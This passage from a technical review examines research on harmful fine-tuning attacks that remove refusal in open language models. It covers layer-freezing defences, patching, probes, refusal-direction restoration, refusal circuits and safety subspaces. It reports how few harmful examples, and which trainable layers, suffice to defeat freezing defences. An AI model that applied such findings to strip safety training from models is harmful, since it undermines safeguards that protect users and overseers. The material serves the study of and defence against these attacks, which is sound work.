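Across these runs and a follow-up with finer patching, refusal under the freeze stayed at or below 4%. The attack was the same fine-tuning, applied only to the unfrozen layers. LoRA was not responsible for the result, since full fine-tuning with the same 18 layers of Llama frozen also left refusal at 0 to 1%.

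Llama's first 18 layers are frozen and nothing below them can change, so they still contribute whatever they did to the safety mechanism, yet the model stops refusing. This supports part of the alternative-pathway hypothesis, but only for the frozen part of the network. The mechanism may continue above layer 17, where fine-tuning could damage it. In the earlier toy example, where the refusal score was a × b × h, such damage would correspond to holding a fixed while b shrinks.

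### The Llama-3.1-8B series

Lee and colleagues froze more and more of Llama and measured the transition again to investigate what the restricted attack had changed. Each row of the table covers three runs on 100 harmful examples.

| Layers frozen | Transition depth in each run |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
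| 0–27 | 30, at least 30, above 30 |

Freezing layers guarantees part of this pattern. The two models are identical below the boundary, so patching there changes nothing and the transition must lie above it. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, the shallowest possible transition is layer 18. Finding that the transition has moved above the boundary is therefore uninformative by itself.

The freeze did not determine how far above the boundary the transition would occur. Patching at layers 18, 21 and 24 restored almost no refusal, and the transition came only at layer 27 or 28. Llama's last seven fine-tuned layers were therefore enough to abolish refusal when stitched onto the original lower layers, whereas in the unrestricted attack the last 16 were not. So the freeze did more than remove the lower half of the usual changes, because it also made training produce changes in the upper layers that could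 abolish refusal on their own.

When Lee and colleagues froze only layers 0 to 5, the attack could still change the layers around the usual transition, and the transition stayed at layer 15. Freezing up to layer 11 gave a mixed result, with patching at layer 15 restoring refusal of 5 to 67% of prompts. The large shift came once the frozen region included layer 15. This shift doesn't depend on using one half as the threshold, because using a quarter or three quarters left the transitions at layer 15 unchanged and moved those at layer 27 by at most one layer.

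The sizes of the weight changes fit this account. As more layers were frozen, the total update shrank to 0.55 times its size in the unrestricted attack, while the average change to each unfrozen matrix grew to 1.57 times. The toy model with three adjustable numbers behaved the same way when one was held fixed.

Lee and colleagues also patched in the opposite direction, with a consistent result. They took the model they had attacked with layers 0 to 17 frozen and copied its state into the original Llama. Copying at layer 28 reduced refusal from 93–95% to zero, although the original's remaining layers were untouched. Copying the state of a comparable model trained on benign data reduced it only to 78–85%. Most of the effect on refusal therefore entered the residual stream between layers 18 and 28.

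The series supports the earlier warning that when a freeze fails to stop an attack, the result does not show how ordinary fine-tuning works. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the upper-layer changes may still have contributed to the unrestricted attack by interacting with the altered states below. But those changes became sufficient only when the freeze blocked the usual route, so the existence of a route above layer 17 is weak evidence about whether unrestricted fine-tuning bypasses the safety mechanism or damages it.

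A move this large appeared only in Llama. Lee and colleagues tried one boundary in each of the other five models. The transition landed two layers above it in Tulu and OLMo-2-7B, two or three in OLMo-2-13B, four in Yi and four to nine in Qwen. In OLMo-2-7B, one of the three unrestricted runs already had its transition at layer 18, the same layer as in the frozen runs. A transition two layers above the boundary could mean that the attack used the nearest layers available, which is a much less striking kind of relocation. The researchers list as a limitation that they ran a full series of boundaries in only one model. They also note that patching one layer gives only an upper limit on where the damage lies, so the changes that matter could be anywhere below the transition.

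### How the dose changes the result

The same freeze sometimes worked with fewer harmful examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts the models refused in these comparisons. The number of examples varies because some models need more before they stop refusing.

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Freeze | Matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5 | 91–96 | 16–24 |
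| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18 | 95–98 | 30–50 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5 | 21–52 | 1–5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2 | 33–60 | 26–35 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13 | 85–93 | 80–87 |

Freezing layers in Llama also protected its refusals at 10 fine-tuning examples, but that protection had collapsed by 25. Lee and colleagues could not run the comparison on OLMo-2-13B because the low numbers of examples they tried, 5 and 10, did not remove its refusals even with no layers frozen.

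The matched freeze makes these results useful because it tests whether the choice of weights matters. Wei and colleagues had also found that a freeze helped most at a small dose, but they had no such control. The choice clearly mattered in Llama, where freezing the lower 18 layers preserved nearly all refusals and freezing the upper 18 preserved about a fifth. So at small doses, harmful fine-tuning works mainly through the lower layers, and the upper layers become an adequate substitute only with more training. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning normally bypasses the lower layers and leaves them unchanged.

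The control was weak for Yi, so its results may not be a real exception. The freeze covered 40 of Yi's 48 layers and shared 32 of them with the matched freeze, so the two would probably perform alike wherever refusal was located. Qwen has the same problem to a lesser extent, with 16 layers in common.

The transition depths may help explain why the protection ends. In Llama, the average transition was at about layer 14 after 10 examples, when freezing still protected the model, and at about layer 18 after 25, when it no longer did. In OLMo-2-7B, the transition was at layer 11 after 25 examples, when freezing still worked, and at layer 16 after 100, when it no longer did. A deeper transition means that changes in the upper layers can defeat refusal with more of the lower network restored. An attack with strong upper-layer changes may therefore need little from the lower layers. This evidence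 is only suggestive because it comes from two models, with measurements three layers apart.

Each run went through its data three times, so a larger dose meant more training as well as more distinct examples. The experiments therefore can't show which of the two made the freeze fail.

A company that offers fine-tuning is more likely to receive an ordinary dataset with a few harmful examples mixed in. Lee and colleagues tested this on Llama with 100 training examples, of which 5, 15 or 35% were harmful. At 5%, the frozen model still refused 74 to 92% of harmful prompts, compared with 0 to 10% when nothing was frozen and 2 to 6% under the matched freeze. The frozen model also learned the legitimate task, as its average loss on new examples fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, slightly worse than the 1.44 to 1.53 reached when nothing was frozen.

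When 15% of the mixed data was harmful, refusal fell to between 8 and 14%, and at 35% it was 0 to 4%. Fifteen harmful examples were therefore enough to make the freeze fail, which fits the results for purely harmful data, where it failed between 10 and 25 examples. The number of harmful examples seems to matter more than their share. Lee and colleagues conclude that the freeze protects a customer whose data accidentally contains a little harmful material, but does not protect against someone who chooses the proportion.

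These experiments used at most 100 harmful examples, all from one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and only one training objective. With other harmful data, the freeze might fail at a different number of examples or through different layers.

### Lost refusals and harmful answers

The attacks succeeded less completely than the near-zero refusal rates suggest. In every model, the judge rated fewer responses unsafe when the lower layers were frozen than when no layers were frozen, and the matched freeze produced little or none of this reduction. The reduction was small in Llama and large in OLMo-2-13B, where the share of responses rated unsafe fell from 89–95% to 23–63%.

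Part of the explanation is that phrase lists and judges classify some answers differently. Across the six models, the share of responses that the judge rated safe but that matched no refusal phrase rose from 7% without a freeze to 30% with one. All but one of these 535 answers were coherent, and two thirds included a legal or ethical warning.

The share varied widely, from 27 of 300 responses in Llama to 161 of 300 in OLMo-2-13B. The evidence that freezing fails is therefore strongest for Llama, which was also the model used in the detailed series. In OLMo-2-13B, the restricted attack was much more effective at removing the usual wording of refusals than at making the model helpful to criminals. Something in the frozen layers evidently still influenced what the model wrote, as one would expect if those layers kept detecting harmful requests and the altered upper layers only partly overrode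 the result.

Lee and colleagues went further and froze all but the last two layers, or all but the last one. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still reduced refusal rates to between 0 and 13% in Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi. The two OLMo models were less affected. OLMo-2-7B refused 33 to 50% of harmful prompts with two trainable layers and 66 to 73% with one, while OLMo-2-13B refused 71 to 78% with two and 90 to 96% with one.

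The position of the trainable layers mattered as well as their number. When Lee and colleagues left the first two layers of OLMo-2-13B trainable instead of the last two, refusal fell to between 1 and 3%, and the judge rated 73 to 86% of responses unsafe. With only the last layer trainable, the judge rated no responses unsafe in any of the three runs, a result no other freeze in the study achieved. The researchers accept that freezing all but the last one or two layers works as a defence for the OLMo models, at least against the attacks they tried.

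When only the last layer was trainable, Qwen's refusal rate fell to 7 to 10%, but the judge rated only 0 to 3% of its answers unsafe. Training that layer evidently suppressed refusal phrases without producing usable harmful answers, so this attack hardly created a route to compliance.

In Llama, by contrast, fine-tuning only the final layer raised the share of responses the judge rated unsafe from 4–5% to 45–62%. The 31 layers below had not changed since safety training, and they pass the final layer a state from which the original model refuses. This is the clearest case so far of harmful answers from a model whose earlier safety computations are intact. It doesn't show that fine-tuning created a new pathway, because the final layer is also the last step of the original mechanism. Fine-tuning could have added something there that outweighs the refusal signal, or it could have stopped that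 layer from passing the signal on.

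## Whether the original refusal signal survives fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every layer, so the original refusal signal, which the alternative-pathway hypothesis requires to persist, may not survive. Researchers have looked for the signal in fine-tuned models with the logit lens, patching and probes, and have tested how easily refusal comes back.

### Refusal and compliance after benign fine-tuning

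Guo and colleagues make the clearest case that the signal survives. For their internal measurements, they used a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with extra safety training on about 10,000 examples. Fine-tuning it on 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate from 0% to 59.6%.

Guo and colleagues applied the logit lens at the position that predicts the first token of the reply. Before fine-tuning, the top refusal logit rose through the late layers and finished above the top compliance logit. After fine-tuning, the refusal logit still rose, but the compliance logit rose earlier and finished higher. They conclude that the refusal signal is still there but compliance overrides it.

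The hypothesis predicts this result, but a general tendency to comply would also produce it. The curves also don't clearly show that the refusal signal kept its strength, because a model's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Refusal and compliance logits of 11 and 14 look like strong compliance, while 8 and 11 look like weak refusal. Both pairs favour compliance equally, since refusal minus compliance is −3 in each.

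Guo and colleagues report the refusal logit curves only for harmful prompts. Harmless prompts would have made a useful comparison, because if the logit also climbs when someone asks for a recipe, part of the climb is unrelated to harm.

### The sharpening in the last layer

The same study looked for the weights to which refusal is most sensitive. For one weight matrix and one harmful prompt, let g be the gradient of the log probability of a refusal. Averaging over N prompts (100 in this case) gives the empirical Fisher matrix,

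F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ.

Its largest eigenvalue, which Guo and colleagues call sharpness, is the highest value that

(1/N) Σ (v · gᵢ)²

can take for any direction v of length one. High sharpness means that a small weight change in some direction would greatly alter the probability of refusing.

The extra safety training reduced sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples reduced it further in the middle layers, but raised it 11.2-fold in the matrix that writes the last MLP block's output to the residual stream. In a comparison model trained on science questions, the same fine-tuning raised the sharpness of correct answers only about 1.2-fold in the last layer. The researchers infer that benign fine-tuning disrupts the final step that routes harmful requests to refusals.

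The 11.2-fold rise in sharpness is weaker evidence than it appears, because sharpness depends on how probable the refusal is. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of log p with respect to that token's logit is 1 − p. If p falls from 0.97 to 0.90, 1 − p rises from 0.03 to 0.10, and its square rises about 11-fold. A model that has become less likely to refuse will therefore tend to show higher sharpness, wherever in the network the change occurred. Accuracy on the science questions fell only from 90.9% to 77.4%, so sharpness should rise less there.

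This arithmetic doesn't explain why the middle layers kept flattening while the last layer sharpened, so the measurement may still help locate the harmful change. But it identifies where a further change to the weights would matter most, which isn't necessarily where the harmful one occurred. The timing also fits the explanation poorly, because these matrices were flat before the benign fine-tuning. Flatness would normally suggest robustness, yet 100 examples still broke refusal.

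### Patching the last layer and the middle layers

Guo and colleagues restored 96.9% of the refusal margin by patching the last layer, which they take as evidence that this layer is the dominant cause of the change. The reverse patch turned the original model's margin negative. But last-layer patches succeed almost automatically, so these results are weak evidence of where the change occurred. The patch would have given much the same result if all the damage had been in layer 3.

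Patches at earlier layers recovered less. This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' harmful fine-tuning experiments, where patching Llama at layer 15 restored most refusals, but the experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Benign fine-tuning experiment | Harmful fine-tuning experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with extra safety training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as released |
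| Data | 100 Alpaca examples | 100 examples of harmful compliance |
| Training | All weights, five passes | LoRA on the attention matrices, three passes |
| Patched positions | Only the one that predicts the first reply token | Every position in the prompt and reply |
| Outcome | Refusal margin for the first token | Refusals in the generated text |
| Recovery | Grows with depth, 96.9% at the last layer | 77–91% of prompts refused after patching layer 15 |

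The choice of patched positions could explain much of the disagreement. When Guo and colleagues replace the state at one position in a middle layer, the attention heads above it can still attend to the fine-tuned states at all the other positions, which may carry the change that the patch was meant to undo. Replacing the states at every position removes that source. A weak result from a single-position patch therefore doesn't show that the upper layers are responsible. Repeating the all-position patch on the benignly fine-tuned model would show whether fine-tuning on benign and harmful data changes the model at different depths.

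The harmful fine-tuning result suggests that the part of the old mechanism above layer 15 still works. But the patch doesn't show what changed below that layer, because replacing the whole state would restore a weakened refusal signal and also remove a new compliance signal.

### Probes fitted before fine-tuning

To test whether fine-tuned models still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones internally, Lee and colleagues fitted a probe to each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned version. In Llama, the chance that a harmful prompt outscored a harmless one was 0.892 to 0.997 across four depths and several amounts of harmful fine-tuning data. Across all six models, after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, it was 0.750 to 0.995. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 0.834 to 0.846, and the probes beat it in 67 of 72 measurements.

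The highest figures are inflated because the researchers fitted and tested the probe on the same prompts. With separate prompts, the range for Llama fell to 0.824–0.942, compared with 0.813 for word frequencies.

Even a perfect probe score would be weak evidence about refusal, because base models with no safety training separate harmful from harmless prompts almost as well. The probes show only that the fine-tuned model can still represent harm.

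In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between recognition and behaviour in three coding models. After training on 300 harmful examples, the models answered 97 to 98% of harmful cybersecurity requests, while probes in the late layers still scored above 0.97. The researchers fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model, so a signal could have shrunk or moved without lowering the score. They accept that the result doesn't prove the original safety mechanism is unchanged.

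The old probe's threshold is more revealing than its ranking of prompts. When Lee and colleagues kept the threshold from the original model, the probe's accuracy was 60% or less in 49 of the 72 measurements, where guessing gives 50%. In some models, the probe classed nearly every prompt as harmless.

A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose harmful prompts used to score 4 and harmless ones 0, with a threshold of 2. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 3, harmful prompts score 1 and harmless ones −3. Harmful prompts still score higher, but every prompt now falls below the threshold. If the model's later layers respond to harm only above some fixed level, this shift could switch refusal off without erasing any information. It would damage the mechanism's input rather than bypass the mechanism. This is only a possibility, because nobody has shown that the later layers use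 the probe's direction in this way.

Lee and colleagues also reset the probe's threshold using only harmless prompts. On the separate Llama prompts, this raised average accuracy from 60.2% to 71.3%, with harmful and harmless prompts weighted equally. The reset corrected part of the probe's decision rule but did not change the model's refusals.

### Putting the refusal signal back

A more direct test is to restore only the refusal signal. Refusals should return if fine-tuning had weakened the signal, but not if something else was overriding it.

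Lee and colleagues added the original refusal direction back into the residual stream at different strengths and in different bands of layers. The best setting for Llama raised refusal to 37%, compared with 92% in the original model. One setting for Qwen reached 98%, but it increased refusal in general, and the model also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, all of which the original had answered.

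The weak recovery in Llama would suggest that the refusal signal was overruled if one direction captured the whole signal. To test whether one direction did, Lee and colleagues took the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' states at one layer and found the single direction that accounted for most of it across prompts. They then added back the whole difference, only the part along that direction, or only the rest. The table shows the percentage of 40 harmful prompts that the model refused, with one row for each fine-tuned model and layer.

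| Model and layer | Whole difference | Main direction only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA on attention and MLP, layer 18 | 90 | 35 | 28 |
| Same model, layer 26 | 95 | 3 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA on attention only, layer 22 | 93 | 0 | 10 |
| Same model, layer 26 | 95 | 0 | 7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B, layer 40 | 85 | 17 | 3 |
| OLMo-2-13B, layer 17 | 93 | 82 | 5 |
| Same model, layer 22 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

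In Llama, one direction doesn't capture the whole change, and in the attention-only run neither part was enough alone. The failure to restore refusal with one direction is therefore weak evidence about whether the signal was missing. In OLMo-2-13B, one direction captured nearly all of the change, but the repair is still ambiguous. Adding the difference back could replace a refusal signal that fine-tuning removed or cancel a compliance signal that it added along the same line, and these are numerically the same operation.

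How much of the original refusal signal survives also seems to depend on the attack. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) compared three ways of making Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answer harmful requests. The first was harmful fine-tuning. The second was reinforcement learning, in which a judge model rewarded harmful answers that the model itself had written. The third was a direct edit that deleted the refusal direction from the weights.

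All three methods made the models almost uniformly compliant. Restoring the original refusal direction strongly repaired the edited models, partly repaired those trained by reinforcement learning, and did not repair the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned models had also lost more of their activity along that direction than the models trained by reinforcement learning, but restoring it wasn't enough, as in the toy model after heavier training.

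The harmful fine-tuning in this study also badly damaged the model's general abilities. The fine-tuned Llama's score fell from 76.9% to 2.4% on school mathematics problems and from 68.3% to 0% on programming problems. Its failures to refuse may therefore come mainly from this general damage rather than from a specific change to refusal. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that the training settings weren't fully matched, and they report no repeat runs.

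The results for reinforcement learning are better evidence that part of the safety mechanism can survive an attack. Models attacked this way answered harmful requests when asked directly, but when asked to judge the same requests, they still rated them as policy violations that a safe assistant should refuse, about as strongly as the original models did. Telling the attacked Qwen model to reflect on safety standards before answering cut its average harmfulness score from 5.0 to 1.0, the lowest possible, without changing its weights.

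With this prompt, the fine-tuned Llama's score fell from 4.9 to 2.5, about as much as the drop from 5.0 to 2.7 after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned Qwen's score fell only from 4.8 to 4.1. Kabir and Tiganj describe the fine-tuned models as barely responsive to the prompt, which is fair for Qwen but not for Llama. Some of Llama's drop could be due to incoherent text from a badly damaged model, but the result doesn't support a clean division between attacks that preserve safety and attacks that destroy it.

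### Evidence that the signal wears down

*RefusalGuard* reports the most direct evidence of erosion. Following Wollschläger and colleagues, the researchers extracted a refusal cone with four directions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tracked it during fine-tuning. Let the columns of the matrix B₀ be the four directions, written as perpendicular unit vectors, and let h be the model's state on a harmful prompt. The strength of the signal is ‖B₀ᵀh‖, the length of h's projection onto those directions. Alignment is this length divided by the length of h, or the share of the state that lies along the cone's directions.

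They also extracted a new cone, B_t, at each checkpoint and measured how far it had moved:

drift = 1 − (1/4)‖B₀ᵀB_t‖∗,

where the last term adds up the cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions, matched as closely as possible. Drift is 0 if the cones span the same space and 1 if they are entirely at right angles.

| Checkpoint | Alignment | Signal strength, relative to the start | Drift | Attack success rate |
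|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 7% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 41% |

The strength of the original refusal signal fell by about a third as harmful answers became more common, whereas it should have stayed near 1.00 if fine-tuning had only overridden the signal. The decline was largest around layer 16 and smaller at layers 8 and 24. About two thirds of the signal remained at the end, so Guo and colleagues could also be right that a refusal signal persists. The two studies may differ more in how they describe their data than in the data itself.

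This correlation doesn't establish that the weaker signal caused the harmful answers. When the researchers penalised movement along the cone's directions during training, the signal ended at 0.90 and the attack success rate at 12%, which suggests that this movement contributes to the harmful answers. But the penalty would also stop fine-tuning from adding a compliance signal along those directions.

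These numbers match the paper's figures for representation fine-tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged and learns edits to the hidden states. That is a reason for caution, because this method might well move hidden states more than ordinary training does. However, *RefusalGuard* shows similar trends for LoRA after ten harmful examples.

The starting alignment of 0.91 is also surprisingly high, since it means that four directions account for 83% of the squared length of a state with 4,096 entries. Directions specific to refusal should account for much less, so the cone may capture much besides refusal. The paper reports that activity became concentrated in fewer of the four directions, but its averages are inconsistent. If the largest of the four shares averages 0.53, the average entropy can be at most 1.21, but the paper gives 1.25.

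Measurements of drift also lack a baseline. Many different directions can control refusal, so extracting a cone twice from an unchanged model might give two different cones. A better test of whether the original directions still control refusal would be to delete them from the fine-tuned model and check whether its remaining refusals disappear.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) also argues for erosion, using a different kind of failure. Earlier work had shown that training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model and a copy fine-tuned on insecure code. At each layer, Giordani subtracted the base model's average state from the instruction-tuned model's to get an "alignment direction". The fine-tuned copy stayed close to the instruction-tuned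 model along this direction in the early layers but moved back towards the base model in the deeper ones.

This is close to the three-model comparison suggested earlier for telling cancellation from bypass, and the result points towards cancellation. But the comparison starts from a raw base model, so safety may be only a small part of the direction. Giordani also took the measurement on the insecure code the copy had just learned to write, where some movement was almost inevitable. The same measurement on harmful requests might look different.

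The differences between the base and instruction-tuned models on insecure code and on toxic conversations shared a prominent direction. Giordani interprets this direction as a common mechanism for good behaviour, which narrow training can damage across all domains at once. But there was no harmless dataset for comparison, so the shared direction could instead be a general effect of instruction tuning. None of these experiments measured refusal, so they make it plausible that harmful fine-tuning erodes the original refusal signal but don't show that it does.

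### How quickly refusal comes back

Guo and colleagues found that very little training was needed to restore safety after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in both Llama and Qwen. After 5,000 benign examples, 50 safety examples were enough. This suggests that fine-tuning had not destroyed the safety mechanism, since rebuilding it might take a lot of training.

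Guo and colleagues also tried a repair that involved no training. They started each reply with a fixed refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry", and let the fine-tuned model continue. This lowered the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version with only 256. They argue that the model can't learn anything about safety from a fixed phrase, and that whatever produced the refusals must therefore have survived fine-tuning.

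The fine-tuned model can still finish a refusal that someone else has started, but that may be all that survived. A base model could have learned to do this in pretraining, because apologies in ordinary text usually lead to some kind of "no". The study doesn't report what happens when a base model gets the same opening, or when the request is harmless. If "I'm sorry" also stops the model from giving a recipe, the repair doesn't depend on whether the request is harmful. The repair works better after more safety training, which suggests that the refusals aren't all inherited from pretraining, but this doesn't show that the model still determines on its own when to refuse.

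After harmful fine-tuning, a model may start a reply with a refusal and still give harmful content. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on harmful cybersecurity examples and tested it on 110 harmful requests. In 83 cases, the reply began with a refusal and went on to give harmful content, including 22 of the 32 cases where the model's probability of opening with a refusal was at least 90%. These results are a reason for caution about the refusal margins in the logit-lens and patching experiments, which cover only the first token.

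The ten-example recovery is harder to dismiss because it involves whole refusals, but it doesn't show that the original refusal signal survived, since refusing is easy to learn. Ten examples that all decline could teach a model to decline almost anything, and a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0%. Guo and colleagues checked general ability after the repair with multiple-choice tests, and scores mostly held up. These tests measure which answer the model gives the highest probability, so a model could score well on them even if it had started refusing harmless requests in conversation.

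Quick changes in the other direction are just as common. Lee and colleagues removed nearly all of Llama's refusals with five harmful examples. If fast recovery shows that refusal survived fine-tuning, this fast loss must show that compliance survived safety training. It probably did, but quick changes in both directions also suggest that these models sit close to the boundary between refusing and complying, so a small change can switch them either way. In the toy model, if the compliance score is only slightly ahead, a small change to any of the three numbers can restore refusal, whether the original cause was damage, a new route or a general tendency to comply.

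To tell whether a safety mechanism survived fine-tuning or was relearned, researchers need a control model that never had it. Jain and colleagues included such a control in their plot-twist experiment, but it also learned quickly, so only the difference between the two models was evidence of survival.

For refusal, the equivalent control would be a model that follows instructions, has had no safety training and answers harmful requests about as often as the fine-tuned model. Researchers would train both models on the same ten safety examples, then test them on harmless requests and on kinds of harm the examples didn't cover. If the fine-tuned model learned to refuse requests involving the new kinds of harm much sooner, without refusing more harmless requests, something from the original safety training must have survived. If both models learned equally fast, the experiment would show only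 that refusal can be taught with few examples.

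## How far refusal can be localised

A route can be called "alternative" only if there was an original one. The freezing experiments treated the original as a particular set of weights or layers. Their results are less informative if a model has several such sets, or if refusal has no clear boundary. Researchers have looked for that boundary with learned masks, weight transplants and measurements of directions, but have found only a rough one.

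### Extracting a refusal circuit

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, define a refusal circuit as a sparse set of components that can produce refusals by itself. Their components are rows of the MLP weight matrices, and each row computes one number in the matrix's output. A mask marks every row as inside or outside the circuit. The researchers left the model's weights alone and trained the masks to minimise

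loss = L(refusals, circuit only) + L(harmful answers, everything except the circuit) + λ × (circuit size),

where L is the negative log probability of the given text. The first term favours a circuit that refuses on its own, and the second favours one whose removal makes the model comply. They used 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and kept the highest-scoring rows, about 1% of the total or less. The attention heads stayed on throughout.

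Yu and colleagues looked for these circuits in models without safety training. The table gives the results on 159 harmful prompts after they removed either the circuit or an equal number of random rows.

| Model | Refused: intact | Refused: circuit removed | Refused: random rows removed | Attack success: intact | Attack success: circuit removed | Attack success: random rows removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
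| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 0% | 38% | 48% | 91% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61% | 1% | 23% | 33% | 89% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B | 36% | 1% | 42% | 42% | 88% | 35% |

The circuits clearly matter for refusal in Llama and Mistral. In Qwen, removing random rows was also very damaging, so the result is weaker evidence that the chosen rows have a special role. The paper's appendix lists the Mistral model as instruction-tuned, so only Llama and Qwen are actually base models. Both refused far more often than the Llama base model that Du and colleagues tested, so a base model's refusal rate evidently depends a lot on the prompts and their format.

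With only the circuit's MLP rows active, all three models refused every harmful prompt. This evidence is limited because the test used about 50 prompts, all of them harmful. The loss does not penalise a circuit for refusing harmless requests, and a model with 99% of its MLP rows switched off may be unable to write anything except a refusal.

A small set of components can also control how a model words its refusals rather than whether it refuses. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that removing 50 of the 350,208 MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B changed the form of the response to 80% of 520 harmful prompts but produced almost no harmful answers. Removing the circuits that Yu and colleagues found did lead to harmful answers, so those circuits affect more than wording.

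### Several circuits in one model

Yu and colleagues repeated the search independently on a single checkpoint of Llama and got different circuits. The average overlap was 0.26, measured as the number of rows in both circuits divided by the number in either, which means two circuits of equal size would share about 41% of their rows. Random sets of the same size would overlap by about 0.005, so the circuits seem to have a common core and a larger part that varies.

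The researchers conclude that the model implements refusal redundantly, but their ablation results suggest that it has no working backups. If the overlap is similar in the base model, removing one circuit leaves about 59% of another in place, yet the model almost never refuses. The second circuit therefore can't take over, at least without the rows it shares with the first. The searches may have sampled different parts of one larger mechanism. Removing only the shared rows, and then only the unshared ones, would help settle this.

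Yu and colleagues also tracked the circuit while they trained Llama to refuse, starting each search from the circuit at the previous checkpoint. The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 0.98 to 0.78 over 20 checkpoints, and the overlap between the base model's circuit and later ones was about 0.60. Starting from the previous circuit keeps these figures high, so they aren't comparable with the 0.26 from independent searches. The search may also have caused some of the change in the circuit. Repeating it from the same starting circuit on an unchanged checkpoint would show how much.

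### Training only the circuit

If refusal belongs to a particular circuit, training that circuit should teach refusal better than training other weights. Yu and colleagues tested this by restricting LoRA's correction to the circuit's rows:

W′ = W + MBA,

where M sets every row of the correction outside the circuit to zero. As a control, they trained the same number of random rows. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench, averaged over four training runs.

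| Model | Before safety training | Circuit rows trained | Random rows trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.3% | 5.5% | 20.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34.0% | 11.3% | 19.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 5.4% | 12.6% |

The circuit did better in every model, but random rows achieved roughly 60 to 80% of its reduction. Refusal can apparently be taught through almost any small part of the MLP layers. The same might be true of compliance, though Yu and colleagues didn't test this.

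Training only the circuit also produced narrower refusal than ordinary LoRA training did. Llama refused 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 18.8% after ordinary LoRA. But attacks using harmful prompts worded to resemble harmless ones still succeeded 62.0% of the time, compared with 64.5% before training and 50.5% after ordinary LoRA.

### Transplanting refusal between models

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, used stitching to add refusal, copying weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. Their largest test used RealSafe-R1-7B and its unaligned counterpart, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They selected 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts that the first model refused and the second answered. The table shows how many of these prompts the stitched models refused.

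| Weights copied | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP | 61 | 33 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| MLP in layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |

Zong and colleagues correctly conclude that the MLP weights carry most of the refusal behaviour, since transplanting them produced 61 refusals and transplanting the attention weights produced 8. But this model's MLP blocks contain about seven times as many weights as its attention blocks, so the gap is not evidence that refusal is more concentrated in the MLP weights. Some refusals also seem to need both parts, because the complete safety-trained model refused all 100 prompts, whereas the two partial transplants produced 69 refusals between them.

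The researchers then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and added them one at a time, at each step choosing the block that produced the most refusals. They ran this search on two pairs of models with three sets of harmful prompts, and layers 8–11 were chosen first all six times. These layers fall within or close to the published safety layers of similar models.

The margins were small, however. On the 100 harmful prompts, layers 8–11 produced 13 refusals and layers 20–23 produced 11. In one of the six searches, no block produced any refusals on its own, and Zong and colleagues broke the tie by counting other safe answers. As they added blocks to the RealSafe pair, refusals went from 13 to 29, 42, 52, 54, 64 and 61. Refusal looks spread over much of the network, with somewhat more of it in the middle.

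The drop from 64 to 61 could be chance, because the models sampled their answers at random. But in a smaller test the last block reduced refusals from 24 to 19 out of 30, and adding a block lowered refusal at least once in five of the six searches. The effect of a block seems to depend on which others are present, so ranking components one at a time can misrepresent the whole mechanism.

### Is there a safety subspace?

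Refusal might instead occupy a set of directions in weight space, each involving many weights. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its chat version and used singular value decomposition to rank the directions of change by size. The k largest directions, the columns of U_k, spanned the candidate safety subspace.

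They then fine-tuned the chat models on either 20,000 mathematics examples or 4,000 harmful ones. For each weight update Δ, they calculated the share that lay in the subspace:

energy kept = ‖U_kU_kᵀΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖².

The candidate subspace contained about equal shares of the harmful update and the mathematics update, and random subspaces contained about as much of each. A subspace specific to safety should contain more of the harmful update. The candidate directions did have unusually strong effects, but on both kinds of training. Keeping only the part of an update along them increased harmfulness more, and improved mathematics more, than keeping an equal part along random directions.

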